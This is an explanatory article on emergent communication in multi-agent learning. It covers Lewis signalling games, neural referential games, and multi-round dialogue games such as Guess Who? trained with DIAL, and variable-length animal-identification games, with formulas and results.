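# Multi-round communication games between learning agents: from referential games to multi-agent reinforcement learning

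## Referential games and what a single message leaves untested

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which researchers give artificial agents a task and a channel for sending symbols, but no meanings for the symbols. The agents are usually neural networks that start from random settings. If they learn to solve the task using the channel, they have developed their own protocol, a set of rules for choosing and interpreting messages. Most of this work uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and adjusts its behavior according to a reward. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn this way at once in an environment they all affect.

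The most common task is the referential game. One agent, the sender, sees a target object and sends a single message. Another, the receiver, sees several candidates and has to pick out the target without replying. In a multi-round game, the agents send messages back and forth before the outcome is scored, so a later message can depend on an earlier one. A round is one exchange in which an agent sends a message and the other can reply. Negotiations, guessing games with questions, and many team tasks in simulated worlds are multi-round games.

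### Lewis's signalling game

These games descend from the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in his 1969 book *Convention*. Lewis treated communication as a coordination problem, in which each player does well only if the players' choices fit together. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) gives the example of dancing, where one partner has to step back when the other steps forward. In the signalling game, the sender observes the state of the world but can only signal, and the receiver acts without seeing the state.

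Take the smallest case. A coin lies in the left box or the right box, each with probability one half. The sender sees where it is and raises a red flag or a blue one. The receiver sees the flag and opens one box. If the coin is there, both players get 1; if not, both get 0. The sender has four possible rules and so has the receiver, which makes sixteen pairings with these average payoffs:

| Sender's rule | Receiver: red → left, blue → right | Receiver: red → right, blue → left | Receiver: always left | Receiver: always right |
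|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin left → red, coin right → blue | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Coin left → blue, coin right → red | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always red | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always blue | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* defines a pairing as a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing its rule alone. Six of the sixteen pairings meet this definition. In two of them, which Lewis called signalling systems, the sender uses a different flag for each box and the receiver reads the flags the matching way, so they win every time. The code is a convention because nothing favours red-for-left over blue-for-left. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, conventions are "up to us" on most philosophical accounts.

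In the other four equilibria, called pooling equilibria, the sender always raises the same flag and the receiver opens the same box whichever flag goes up. The players win half the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the receiver ignores the flag and the sender never changes it. If the coin were in the left box 80% of the time, the receiver's best reply to such a sender would be to open the left box every time, which *Communication and Representation* (2020) calls the "best available cover-all behavior".

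Players can also mix their rules. Let $p$ be the probability that the sender raises red when the coin is on the left, and $q$ the probability of red when it is on the right. Let $x$ be the probability that the receiver opens the left box on seeing red, and $y$ the probability of opening it on seeing blue. The average payoff then works out to

$$J = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,(p-q)(x-y).$$

The factor $p-q$ measures how much the flag depends on the coin, and $x-y$ measures how much the receiver's choice depends on the flag. If either factor is zero, raising the other does not increase the players' reward. If both are slightly positive, each player gains by raising its own factor, and the pair gradually develops a signalling system.

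This fits what the philosopher Brian Skyrms found when he replaced Lewis's rational players with evolving populations: in simple cases like this one, almost every starting point leads to a signalling system. Larger games reach one less reliably. With three boxes and three flags, two boxes can end up sharing a flag while the third box has two flags, and the players win two times in three. Huttegger (2007) showed that evolution can reach such partly working codes, though unlike perfect ones they are unstable under drift, meaning random changes that don't reduce the players' success.

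### The game with neural networks

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, gave a version of this game to two neural networks, with photographs in place of boxes. One game ran as follows:

1. The program drew two photographs at random and marked one as the target.
2. The sender received both, always with the target first, so it knew which was which.
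3. The sender picked one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.
4. The receiver got the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and pointed to one of them.
5. If it pointed to the target, both networks got a reward of 1. Otherwise both got 0.

The photographs showed 463 everyday concepts such as cats, apples and cars. A separate image-recognition network turned each picture into a list of numbers, which the agents received instead of raw pixels. The sender scored every symbol, converted the scores into probabilities and drew one symbol according to them. The receiver scored how well the symbol matched each picture and drew its choice in the same way. The two agents shared no weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what a network does), and they learned only from whether the receiver had chosen the right picture. Without the random order in step 4, the receiver would also have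 got the target first and could have won every game without reading the symbol.

Drawing a symbol creates a technical problem. Networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards through smooth calculations, and a discrete choice among symbols is not smooth. Lazaridou and colleagues used REINFORCE, a rule from 1992 that gets round this by trial and error:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t R^t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\Big]$$

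Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that an agent with weights $\theta$ assigns to choice $a_t$ after observing $o_t$. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is the change in the weights that would make that choice more likely, and $R^t$ is the reward from step $t$ onward. The update therefore makes each choice more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. In the one-message game, the sum has a single term for each agent, for the sender's symbol or the receiver's pick. If a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives 0, a win makes both choices more likely and a loss changes nothing. Many implementations subtract an average reward so that a loss makes both choices less likely.

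The main alternative, the Gumbel-softmax trick, replaces the discrete draw with a smooth approximation during training, and it has become more common. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026), in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*, tabulate 34 studies of codes whose parts can recombine as words do. Of these, 16 use the trick, 11 use REINFORCE, and the rest mix methods or use others.

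After 50,000 training games, Lazaridou and colleagues' agents won 99 or 100% of test games in all eight configurations. The number of symbols they used depended on the sender's design. An "informed" sender, which compared the two pictures feature by feature, used 38 or 58 of its 100 symbols, depending on the picture format. A generic "agnostic" sender used only two symbols, even with 100 available, and still won 99% of the time. The symbols showed some sign of human-like concepts. In the best configuration, they matched 20 broad categories, such as mammals and weapons, with 46% purity, 27 points above chance. When the two agents were given different photographs of the same kinds of thing (a Chihuahua for one, a Boston Terrier for the other), they still won at least 92% of games.

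A later test cast doubt on whether the symbols stood for concepts. In 2018, Diane Bouchacourt and Marco Baroni trained agents on the original game and then tested them on blobs of random noise. The agents did nearly as well on the noise as on the photographs, as Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) recount in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*. A blob of noise contains nothing to name, so the agents probably used the symbols to compare shallow visual properties. With two pictures, one symbol for "the brighter one" and another for "the darker one" would be enough to identify the target.

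### Messages and actions

Once agents can do things as well as talk, researchers usually describe the setting as a partially observable Markov game. Several agents act over a series of time steps in a world whose state changes, and each agent sees only part of that state. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, divide each agent's actions into two separate sets: environment actions, which affect the world directly, and communication actions, which are symbols that the other agents observe one step later. With $N$ agents, the world then moves according to

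$$s_{t+1} = \mathcal{T}(s_t,\, a^e_1, \dots, a^e_N),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a^e_i$ is the environment action of agent $i$. If messages are free, rewards depend on the same quantities, and each agent tries to maximise its own total over time, usually with a discount on later rewards. Messages appear nowhere in the formula. One agent's message can alter the world only by altering what some agent does. (When messages cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified, game theorists call them cheap talk.)

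The referential game is a very simple case of this framework. The sender can take only a communication action, and the receiver can take only an environment action, which is pointing. The game ends after each has acted once.

### What a win leaves open

*ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020), a naming scheme and software kit for these games, classifies the basic version as "0-round" because the receiver can't send anything back. If the symbol fits both pictures, the receiver has to guess. A person would ask a question, and asking a good one requires working out which missing fact separates the remaining candidates. The one-message game doesn't test whether an agent can do that. When people play reference games, they take more than one turn. In the human baseline in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026), pairs identify puzzle shapes called tangrams across 42 dialogues, taking 10,254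 turns for 3,288 targets, or about three turns per target.

Lazaridou and colleagues' networks also carried no memory from one game to the next, apart from slow changes in their weights. Human pairs build on what they have already said. In the recordings behind *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (2025), ten pairs of students matched the same picture cards of dogs and of baskets four times. By the second round, they had replaced long descriptions with short labels that both partners understood, and were using about half as many words. Repeating a game and letting players talk freely does not guarantee this kind of learning, though. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* reports that current multimodal language models win such games without settling on names specific to a particular partnership.

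When one agent only sends and the other only receives, the sender has no reason to be able to understand its own language. Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues argue in their survey *Emergent Language* (2024) that codes from such fixed roles are little more than directives, with one agent instructing and the other obeying. Letting both agents play both roles may not be enough to produce a single language. In a 2019 game by Bouchacourt and Baroni, agents that switched roles at random still used different codes for the same meanings depending on their role.

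The rules also require the receiver to choose after one message, so neither agent has to decide whether it has enough information. They don't have to decide whether to communicate at all either, since the sender has no other way to earn reward. That changes when agents can use other means. Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel let agents move around a simulated world, and when the researchers closed the verbal channel, the agents coordinated by pointing, guiding and pushing.

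Some well-known weaknesses of this research do not depend on the number of messages. Most experimenters test agents only with the partners they trained with, which leaves open whether an unfamiliar agent could understand them. A single message is enough to test this. *Drawing with Strangers* (2026) does so with senders that draw sketches instead of choosing symbols, and finds that training in larger populations makes the sketches easier for unfamiliar agents to read.

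### The case for the simple game

Still, the one-message game has an advantage over richer games, which is that task success reflects how well the agents communicate. Lowe and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of how the field measures communication, accept it as an adequate measure here. The agents can only exchange signals and choose based on them, so if they win more often, the sender has probably become clearer or the receiver better at understanding. Lazaridou and Baroni go further and say that success in a referential game "trivially depends" on having a code.

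With two pictures in random order, a receiver that ignores the symbol wins half its games. In a version by Serhii Havrylov and Ivan Titov with 127 distractors, it would win fewer than one in a hundred. A success rate well above these shows that the receiver is using the message, provided the experimenter has ruled out other cues such as the order of the pictures.

Each added freedom weakens that inference. With several rounds, the length of a conversation can become a signal. Lazaridou and Baroni cite two studies in which agents informed each other by when they stopped, and the symbols they sent hardly mattered. When agents can also act in a world, a team may score higher because its members have learned to act better. A drop in score when the channel is switched off is weak evidence too, because the channel may have helped only by giving the networks extra capacity to learn. Lowe and colleagues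 trained agents whose messages predicted their own next moves but had no effect on other agents. They therefore proposed separate tests for positive signalling (messages that relate to what the sender sees or does) and positive listening (messages that change what the receiver does).

The defenders are right that the simple game shows whether information got through. But the noise blobs show that success in the game reveals little about the kind of language the agents used. Adding rounds and actions gives researchers a chance to observe questions, memory and choice, but they then have to run extra tests to know what the score means.

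### Why more rounds make learning harder

Suppose the receiver asks two questions, the sender answers both, and the receiver then guesses. The agents have made five choices and get one reward. REINFORCE applies that reward to all five, so a useless question followed by a lucky guess is reinforced as strongly as a good question. Working out which earlier message or action deserves the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem. Luck averages out over enough games, but the number of games needed tends to grow with the number of choices. Sharing one reward among the agents makes it even harder to assign credit. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists more than a dozen systems in which every agent gets the same signal regardless of what it contributed.

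Non-stationarity arises because each agent's partner is also learning, so the partner's behaviour keeps changing. A receiver may have just learned that a certain symbol goes with dogs when the sender starts using it for anything brown. In a game with one message, this change disrupts only the reading of that message. In a dialogue, a change in the first question also changes the context of every later message, so responses that worked after the old question may fail after the new one. Lazaridou and Baroni attribute much of the difficulty with discrete symbols to non-stationarity. In the 2016 experiments of Jakob Foerster and colleagues, discrete messages gave no consistent benefit as the environment became more complex, and only a marginal one when the agents had to share the same weights. One remedy is to give the agents information about each other's behaviour only during training.

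The sender and receiver also have to improve together, as the formula for the two boxes shows. The sender's gain from signalling more clearly is proportional to $x-y$, the receiver's attention to the flag, and the receiver's gain from attending to the flag is proportional to $p-q$, the sender's clarity. When both are near zero, neither agent has much incentive to change, and random noise in the rewards can easily swamp what little there is. Adding rounds creates more of these dependencies. A question brings no reward unless the other agent can interpret it, and an answer brings none unless the first agent can use it, so asking, answering and using the answer all have to emerge at about the same time.

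Engineers can avoid part of this problem by letting agents send lists of continuous numbers instead of symbols. Training can then pass the listener's errors back through the channel to adjust the speaker. But Lazaridou and Baroni observe that this in effect turns the two agents into a single large network with access to each other's internal states.

### From one message to agents that act

Researchers have extended the game in several directions. One early extension came from game theory. In *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*, Skyrms (2008) joined simple signalling games into networks that can process information and make group decisions.

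In 2017, Havrylov and Titov trained neural network agents to send strings of up to 14 symbols instead of a single symbol. The agents developed a hierarchical scheme in which one symbol stood for food, a second narrowed it to baked food, and a third narrowed it to pizza. These messages are richer, but each game still has only one because the receiver cannot reply.

Emilio Jorge and colleagues introduced replies in 2016, the same year as the photograph game, with agents that played a version of Guess Who? Lazaridou and colleagues cited this work in a footnote as an example of how their own framework could be extended. Katrina Evtimova and colleagues then let the length of the conversation vary, and their agents tended to take more turns on harder cases. The agents in these games still had to identify a target, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni's role-switching agents had to choose the better of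 two tools for a given fruit, with one agent knowing the fruit and the other the tools. Negotiation games changed the task further by giving the agents different interests.

The settings furthest from referential games are those where agents act between messages, in two-dimensional grids or simulated buildings. Communication is then one of several tools the agents have, and the research often has different aims. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) covers work that uses communication to complete a particular task, and distinguishes it from emergent-language research, which studies what symbolic language develops. Researchers with the first aim may accept messages that nobody can interpret, as long as the agents perform well.

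### How the research is distributed

Most of the field has stayed near the starting point. Peters and colleagues searched the literature in June 2024, found 181 relevant papers and sorted them by the type of game. A count of the entries in their table gives:

| Type of game | Entries |
|---|---|
| Referential | 86 |
| Grid world | 45 |
| Reconstruction (the receiver must recreate the target instead of choosing it) | 32 |
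| Question-answer | 10 |
| Continuous world | 10 |
| Other | 17 |

"Question-answer" is their name for a referential game with several rounds, so the one-message form outnumbers it by more than eight to one. The figures are rough because a paper can appear under more than one heading, and two of the ten question-answer entries also count as referential. The count of ten also understates the amount of multi-round work, because a negotiation study is listed under "other" and agents in a grid world may exchange messages at many time steps.

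Newer surveys do little to change this picture. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) describes the signalling game as one of the simplest and most common in the literature. Bailey and colleagues (May 2026) call Lewis's games "by far the most common" type of task. Of the 34 studies they review, two, from 2017 and 2019, use a referential game with several steps, and three use an interactive environment. Their selection may underrepresent dialogue because it favours research on how codes acquire word-like structure, where a single message is convenient.

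In February 2026, Chen and colleagues still described question-answer games as "less widely adopted". Their examples of multi-step dialogue are Jorge's guessing game from 2016 and a negotiation study from 2018. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they reuse much of Peters and colleagues' classification and its wording.

The one-message game also has new uses. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (October 2026) applies its definitions to networks that encode information as ordinary text and then reconstruct it. But research on agents that invent a code from scratch may have passed its peak. Peters and colleagues counted 41 publications for 2020 and 16 for 2023. They suggest this is possibly because the field's specialist workshops had lapsed and because large language models, which already use human language, had drawn attention away.

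## Guess Who?: a fixed number of questions and answers

In the board game Guess Who?, each of two players has a hidden character from a set of 24 illustrated faces. They take turns asking yes-or-no questions until one of them works out which face the other has. Jorge, Kågebäck and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language*, turned this into a cooperative game for two neural networks, one of which only asks while the other only answers. The larger version runs as follows:

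1. The program draws four of the 24 faces at random and makes one of them the target.
2. The asker sees all four faces. The answerer sees only the target.
3. The asker sends one word from a vocabulary of two, four or eight.
4. The answerer replies with one of two symbols, which the researchers call yes and no.
5. The agents repeat steps 3 and 4.
6. The asker picks a face. If it is the target, both agents get a reward of 1. Otherwise both get 0.

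In the smaller version, the asker has two faces and one question. Guessing at random wins half of these games and a quarter of the games with four faces. Neither the words nor the answers "yes" and "no" have a meaning at the start.

In the photograph game, the sender saw both pictures and could pick out what set the target apart. In Guess Who?, the answerer has no information about the other candidates and can send only one bit (a choice between two options) per round. The asker can tell which differences matter but not which face is the target. Neither can do well unless the answerer's reply depends on the asker's word.

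### Learning from reward alone

Jorge and colleagues adapted a training method from earlier the same year. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had compared two ways of teaching agents to communicate. In the simpler one, reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), sending a message is an action like any other. Each agent learns a function $Q(o, h, u)$, which estimates the total reward it will collect if it takes action $u$ after observing $o$, with $h$ as its memory of the game so far. Training reduces the gap between this estimate and what actually follows:

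$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[(r + \gamma \max_{u'} Q(o', h', u') - Q(o, h, u))^2\big]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $o'$ and $h'$ are the next observation and memory, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, set to 1 in these experiments so that later rewards count in full. The agent takes a random action 5% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This method learns values, while REINFORCE adjusts action probabilities directly, but in both, a message gets credit only through the reward that eventually follows it.

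Foerster and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. Two agents each see a random bit, $s_1$ and $s_2$. The first sends a one-bit message, the second chooses an action $a$ (1 or 2), and both receive a reward of $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a}$. If the second agent knew $s_1$, it could get 1 every time. Early in training, though, it acts more or less at random, so either message earns the first agent an average of 0, whatever bit it saw. The first agent correctly estimates the value of each message as 0, so it has no reason to prefer either. As in the two-box problem, a sender gains nothing by being clear while the receiver ignores its messages.

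### Letting the listener's errors reach the speaker

The second method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), uses continuous messages during training, so that a correction (the gradient) computed from the listener's errors can pass back through the channel to the speaker. In the two-bit example, this gradient depends on what the listener saw and did, so the corrections from wins and losses no longer cancel out.

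Once training is over, the agents have to use discrete messages. Foerster and colleagues bridge the two stages by treating the speaker's output $m$ differently in each:

$$\hat m = \begin{cases} \text{Logistic}(m + n), \quad n \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2) & \text{in training} \\ 1 \text{ if } m > 0, \text{ otherwise } 0 & \text{in use} \end{cases}$$

The logistic function maps any number into the range between 0 and 1, and $n$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without the noise, the speaker could encode many different messages in a single number, for instance by sending 0.1 for one face and 0.2 for the next. The agents would then do very well in training but badly in use, when rounding to 0 or 1 removes those distinctions. Noise makes neighbouring values hard to tell apart, so the speaker can communicate reliably only by making $m$ strongly positive or strongly negative,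 where the logistic curve is nearly flat and noise barely changes the result. Foerster and colleagues calculate that with $\sigma$ above about 2, the listener can reliably distinguish only two values.

### The switch riddle

They tested both methods on a well-known riddle. Each day a warden puts a randomly chosen prisoner in a room with a light switch. The prisoner can flip the switch and can announce that everyone has visited the room. The prisoners all go free if the announcement is true and all die if it is false. They have no other way to communicate. In the simulated version, a correct announcement earned 1, a false one −1 and silence 0, and the game ended after 6 days with three prisoners or 10 days with four.

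With three prisoners, all the learning methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes. DIAL was fastest when the agents shared one set of weights. In DIAL's strategy, the first visitor turns the switch on. After that, "on" means that one prisoner has visited and "off" means two. A newcomer who finds the switch on turns it off. A newcomer who finds it off from the third day onward must be the third visitor and makes the announcement.

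Four prisoners were much harder, with $4^{354288}$ possible joint strategies by Foerster and colleagues' count. DIAL with shared weights again did best, while RIAL agents with separate weights did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL with separate weights did about as well as RIAL, so its full advantage depended on shared weights. Zaiem and Bennequin (2019), in *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put DIAL's score at 100% of the maximum for three prisoners and about 90% for four. An earlier method from Foerster's group usually reached the same scores but took about 20 times as long. It also depended on shared weights. *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016) reports that without them, the agents were essentially unable to learn even with three prisoners.

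One NIPS referee for *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) worried that DIAL might not scale to many agents, because its performance dropped with four prisoners and it missed the optimal strategy despite roughly ten times as much training.

Another of Foerster and colleagues' tasks is closer to Guess Who? because two agents exchange several messages before either scores. Each agent sees a handwritten digit and has to name the other's digit after five steps, sending one bit at a time. Only four of the bits arrive in time to be useful, the minimum needed to encode ten digits. DIAL agents learned to send the digit as a binary code spread over the four messages, while RIAL agents failed to learn the task. DIAL's gradient helps with credit assignment here as well as with getting started, because it links the final error to each earlier bit.

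### How well the agents could possibly do

Jorge and colleagues kept DIAL's gradient but replaced single bits with a vocabulary of any size, gave each agent its own weights, and raised the noise gradually during training. Their agents also learned directly from the pictures, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas Lazaridou and colleagues had used a pretrained image-recognition network.

A small vocabulary limits how often the agents can win. Suppose there are two words, A and B, and each always stands for the same yes-or-no question. Every face then has one of four answer patterns: yes to both, no to both, yes to only A, or yes to only B. At best, the agents can spread the 24 faces evenly, six to a pattern.

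Now take the game with two faces. Once the program has drawn the target, 23 faces remain for the other picture, and 5 of them share the target's pattern. In the other 18 cases, at least one of the words separates the two faces, and the asker can choose that word because it sees both. If neither word separates them, it has to guess. The highest possible average score is therefore

$$\frac{18}{23} + \frac12 \cdot \frac{5}{23} \approx 0.89.$$

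This maximum rises quickly with more words. Four words allow 16 patterns, and the same reasoning gives a maximum of about 0.986. With eight words, every face can have its own pattern.

With four faces and two questions, the asker does best to use both words. The answers reveal the target's pattern, and the asker guesses among whichever of its faces share it. If $k$ of the three other faces do, it is right with probability $1/(k+1)$, so the ceiling is

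$$\frac{\sum_{k=0}^{3} \frac{1}{k+1}\binom{5}{k}\binom{18}{3-k}}{\binom{23}{3}} = \frac{816 + 382.5 + 60 + 2.5}{1771} \approx 0.71.$$

The asker contributes almost nothing in this second case, because it asks both words every time and the answerer could send the same two bits without being asked.

The agents can beat 0.71 only if a word's meaning changes between rounds. The asker might use word A to ask about hair in the first round and about glasses in the second. The pair then has more than two questions available, and the asker can choose those that suit its four faces. Jorge and colleagues compare such words to homographs like "rock", which can mean a stone or a kind of music depending on the context. To interpret them, the answerer has to remember which round it is in.

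### What the agents learned

In the game with two faces, agents with two words came close to the 0.89 ceiling, and agents with four or more words passed it. With four faces, vocabulary size made much less difference. In a first set of experiments, Jorge and colleagues found that some agents with four faces and only two words scored above 0.71, which agents with fixed word meanings can't exceed on average. One training run never got beyond guessing, and three others learned a partly working protocol and then lost it. Non-stationarity might explain these collapses, though Q-learning can be unstable for other reasons.

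The researchers tried to translate the words by looking at which faces got which answers. In one pair of agents with two words, the asker seemed to use A to ask something like whether the top of the head was very light or very dark. Two of the faces got the same answers to both words, so the asker could only guess between them. In his later doctoral thesis, *Word Representations for Emergent Communication and Natural Language Processing*, co-author Mikael Kågebäck (2018) interprets a map of the faces built from the agents' answers as showing that the agents divided the set mainly by hair colour. But they may only have been using brightness along the top edge of the tiny pictures, which would produce much the same division. Agents in the photograph game did well using this sort of shallow cue.

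To test whether the agents were memorising the 24 pictures, Jorge and colleagues also trained them on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 celebrities. With four faces and 8 or 16 words, the agents scored about as well as on the original set. A model trained on 90% of the photographs did about equally well on the remaining 10%, so it had not simply memorised pictures. It might still have learned to recognise some of the people, because CelebA has about twenty photographs of each celebrity and Jorge and colleagues describe splitting the data by image, which could put the same person in both sets.

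### Evidence of a real dialogue

A game with two questions need not involve dialogue, because the asker could choose both questions as soon as it sees the faces. Jorge and colleagues tested for this in agents trained on CelebA with an eight-word vocabulary. When they changed only the first answer, keeping the faces and the first question fixed, the second question changed in 93% of situations. An asker that ignored the answer would not have changed its second question, so this is good evidence of positive listening.

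The check shows that the asker reacted to the answer, but it is weaker evidence that the second question was sensible. An asker that picked its second word arbitrarily after each answer would still use different words after different answers 87.5% of the time.

A second experiment tested whether the conversation's history helped the agents win. Jorge and colleagues built a version of the answerer whose memory they wiped between rounds, so that it couldn't tell a first question from a second. In the game with four faces and eight words, pairs with this answerer scored lower on average over six runs. An answerer with memory can, in principle, give a second-round word up to 16 meanings, one for each combination of the first question (eight options) and the first answer (two). Without memory, each word has a single meaning throughout. Wiping the memory also removes some of the network's computing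 capacity, which could account for part of the drop. (The designers of a later game, Task & Talk, took away the answerer's memory on purpose, to obtain a compositional code.)

The two checks are reasonable evidence of dialogue, since the asker used the answers and the answerer used what had come before. Kågebäck says that, to his knowledge, this was the first paper to measure such an ability in deep reinforcement learning.

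### Noise that rises during training

Too much noise could prevent the agents from learning anything, while too little let them squeeze extra information into the continuous messages, so they did very well in training but badly once the messages became discrete. Jorge and colleagues therefore raised the noise level $\sigma$ steadily from 0.1 to 1. The agents could first find a rough code over a clear channel and then had to make it more robust. The idea comes from curriculum learning, in which training moves from easy examples to harder ones.

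They compared this schedule with constant noise levels of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in the game with four faces and two words. Agents trained with rising noise learned faster and finished with better scores than those trained at any constant level. The comparison covered one small game, with twelve runs for the rising schedule and five for each constant level, so the size of the advantage may not carry over to other tasks.

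Foerster and colleagues' tests help explain the trade-off. Agents tend to overload a message when they have too few bits for the task. In the digit game with noise of 0.5, agents that could send only one useful bit kept about 70% of their training score once their messages became discrete, while agents with four useful bits kept all of it.

Researchers have since found other ways to bridge the two stages. In the straight-through method, the listener receives a true 0 or 1 during training, but the program computes the gradient as if the message had been smooth. *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation* (2023) compares several options across several tasks. DIAL's original noise unit came last in one task, while a straight-through version of the same unit was the only option consistently among the best. *Learning to Communicate Through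 Implicit Communication Channels* (2024) replaces the noise unit with the Gumbel-softmax trick and still passes gradients between agents, as DIAL does.

### Limits of the experiment

Jorge and colleagues gave the agents separate weights because they thought this more reasonable from a human perspective. But gradients still passed between the agents during training, which *Generalizing Emergent Communication* (2020) compares to knowing how the other agent would have reacted to a slightly different message. Nobody has that kind of access to a human partner, or to a program whose inner workings are hidden. Kågebäck, one of Jorge's coauthors, questions whether passing gradients this way is biologically plausible, though he adds that listeners probably do give speakers some sign of whether they have understood.

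This matters because the agents' success depends heavily on the gradient passed between them. RIAL agents, which learn from reward alone, struggled with the four-prisoner task and failed at the digit game. Five years later, *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders* (2021) still described communication between separately trained agents, with no gradient between them, as a problem that existing work had not solved satisfactorily. The Guess Who? results therefore show that two networks can develop a dialogue when they are trained jointly, but provide little evidence about whether two independent learners would.

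The dialogue is also very short. Two yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most four possibilities, which is the number of faces in the larger game. Language models, which don't have to invent a language, now play much longer versions in English. In the one-player version in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025), a model must identify one of 100 characters with at most eight questions and one guess. The researchers tightened the rules because the standard version allowed 40 questions for 24 characters, so a model could win by going through the names one by one.

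The roles in Jorge and colleagues' game never change either, so neither agent has to learn the whole language. The asker also can't choose how many questions to ask. If the first answer rules out every face but one, the asker still has to ask a second question before it can guess.

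## Identifying animals in a conversation of variable length

Evtimova, Drozdov and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game*, replaced the fixed number of questions in Guess Who? with a conversation that the receiver can end when it has heard enough. They also gave the two agents different kinds of information. The standard game runs as follows:

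1. The program picks one of 60 mammals at random and shows the sender a photograph of it.
2. The sender sends a message of 32 bits.
3. The receiver, which has a short written description of each mammal, decides whether to stop or go on.
4. If it goes on, it sends back 32 bits of its own, and the sender answers with a new message.
5. When the receiver stops, or after ten rounds at most, it picks the description that it thinks fits the photograph.

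The descriptions average nine words. The receiver gets each one as the mean of its word vectors, which are lists of numbers that another program learned from large amounts of text. The sender gets the output of a pretrained image-recognition network. Because the receiver has no pictures, the agents can't compare brightness, as those in the photograph game could.

### The sender and the receiver

In round $t$, the sender combines the photograph $o_s$ and the receiver's last message $m_r^{t-1}$ into a summary $h_s$. From this it computes a probability for each bit $j$ of its own message:

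$$h_s = f_s(o_s, m_r^{t-1}), \qquad P(m_{s,j}^t = 1) = \sigma(w_j^\top h_s + b_j)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $w_j$ and $b_j$ are learned weights. The sender has no memory, so apart from random draws during training, only the receiver's message can make the sender's second answer differ from its first.

The receiver does have a memory, $h_r^t$, which it updates after each message. The memory determines both the probability of stopping ($s^t = 1$) and the probability of each description $o_r$:

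$$h_r^t = f_r(m_s^t, h_r^{t-1}), \qquad P(s^t = 1) = \sigma(w^\top h_r^t + b), \qquad P(o_r) = \frac{\exp(g(o_r)^\top h_r^t)}{\sum_{o'} \exp(g(o')^\top h_r^t)}$$

The function $g$ turns a description into numbers that the receiver can compare with its memory. If the receiver continues the conversation, it builds its message from its memory and an average of all the descriptions, weighted by the probability it assigns to each. A receiver whose most likely candidates are two kinds of wolf can therefore send a different message from one whose most likely candidates are two kinds of whale.

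During training, the agents sample their bits and stopping decisions from these probabilities. During testing, they choose the more likely option, so the receiver stops the first time its stopping probability exceeds one half.

### Three terms in one loss

Evtimova and colleagues did not pass gradients through the channel as DIAL does. They trained the agents to reduce a loss with three parts:

$$L = -\log P(o_r^*) \;-\; \sum_t \Big[(R - B_s)\log P(m_s^t) + (R - B_r)\big(\log P(s^t) + \log P(m_r^t)\big)\Big] \;-\; \sum_t \Big[\lambda_s H(s^t) + \lambda_m\big(H(m_s^t) + H(m_r^t)\big)\Big]$$

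The first part is the cross-entropy, which is large when the receiver gives the correct description $o_r^*$ a low probability. The receiver therefore finds out the right answer after every game, whereas the receiver in the photograph game found out only whether it had won.

The second part is REINFORCE, which trains both agents' messages and the receiver's decisions to stop or continue. The reward $R$ is 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise. The baselines $B_s$ and $B_r$ are estimates of the reward, which two extra networks make from what each agent knows at that point. A choice becomes more likely only if the reward is higher than the estimate. The baselines reduce the noise in training but don't solve the credit assignment problem, since all the messages in a conversation still share one final reward.

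The third part of the loss rewards entropy $H$, a measure of randomness that is highest when both values of a bit are equally likely. This keeps the agents from settling on a code too early. It also pushes the receiver's probability of stopping after each message towards one half, at which conversations would last about two rounds on average. The loss has no explicit penalty for talking, and a receiver that always used all ten rounds would lose no reward, so this push towards one half is the only part of the loss that directly discourages long conversations.

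### Results on familiar and unfamiliar animals

Evtimova and colleagues mostly report accuracy@K, which counts a game as a success if the right description is among the K that the receiver rates most likely. They chose it to avoid penalizing near misses, such as confusing a kangaroo with a wallaby. K is a tenth of the number of descriptions, so a random ranking succeeds 10% of the time in every test. In the tests with new animals, the list of descriptions still includes the 60 training mammals.

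| Test | Descriptions | K | Chance | Accuracy@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the 60 training mammals | 60 | 6 | 10% | 96.6% |
| 10 mammals absent from training | 70 | 7 | 10% | up to 45% |
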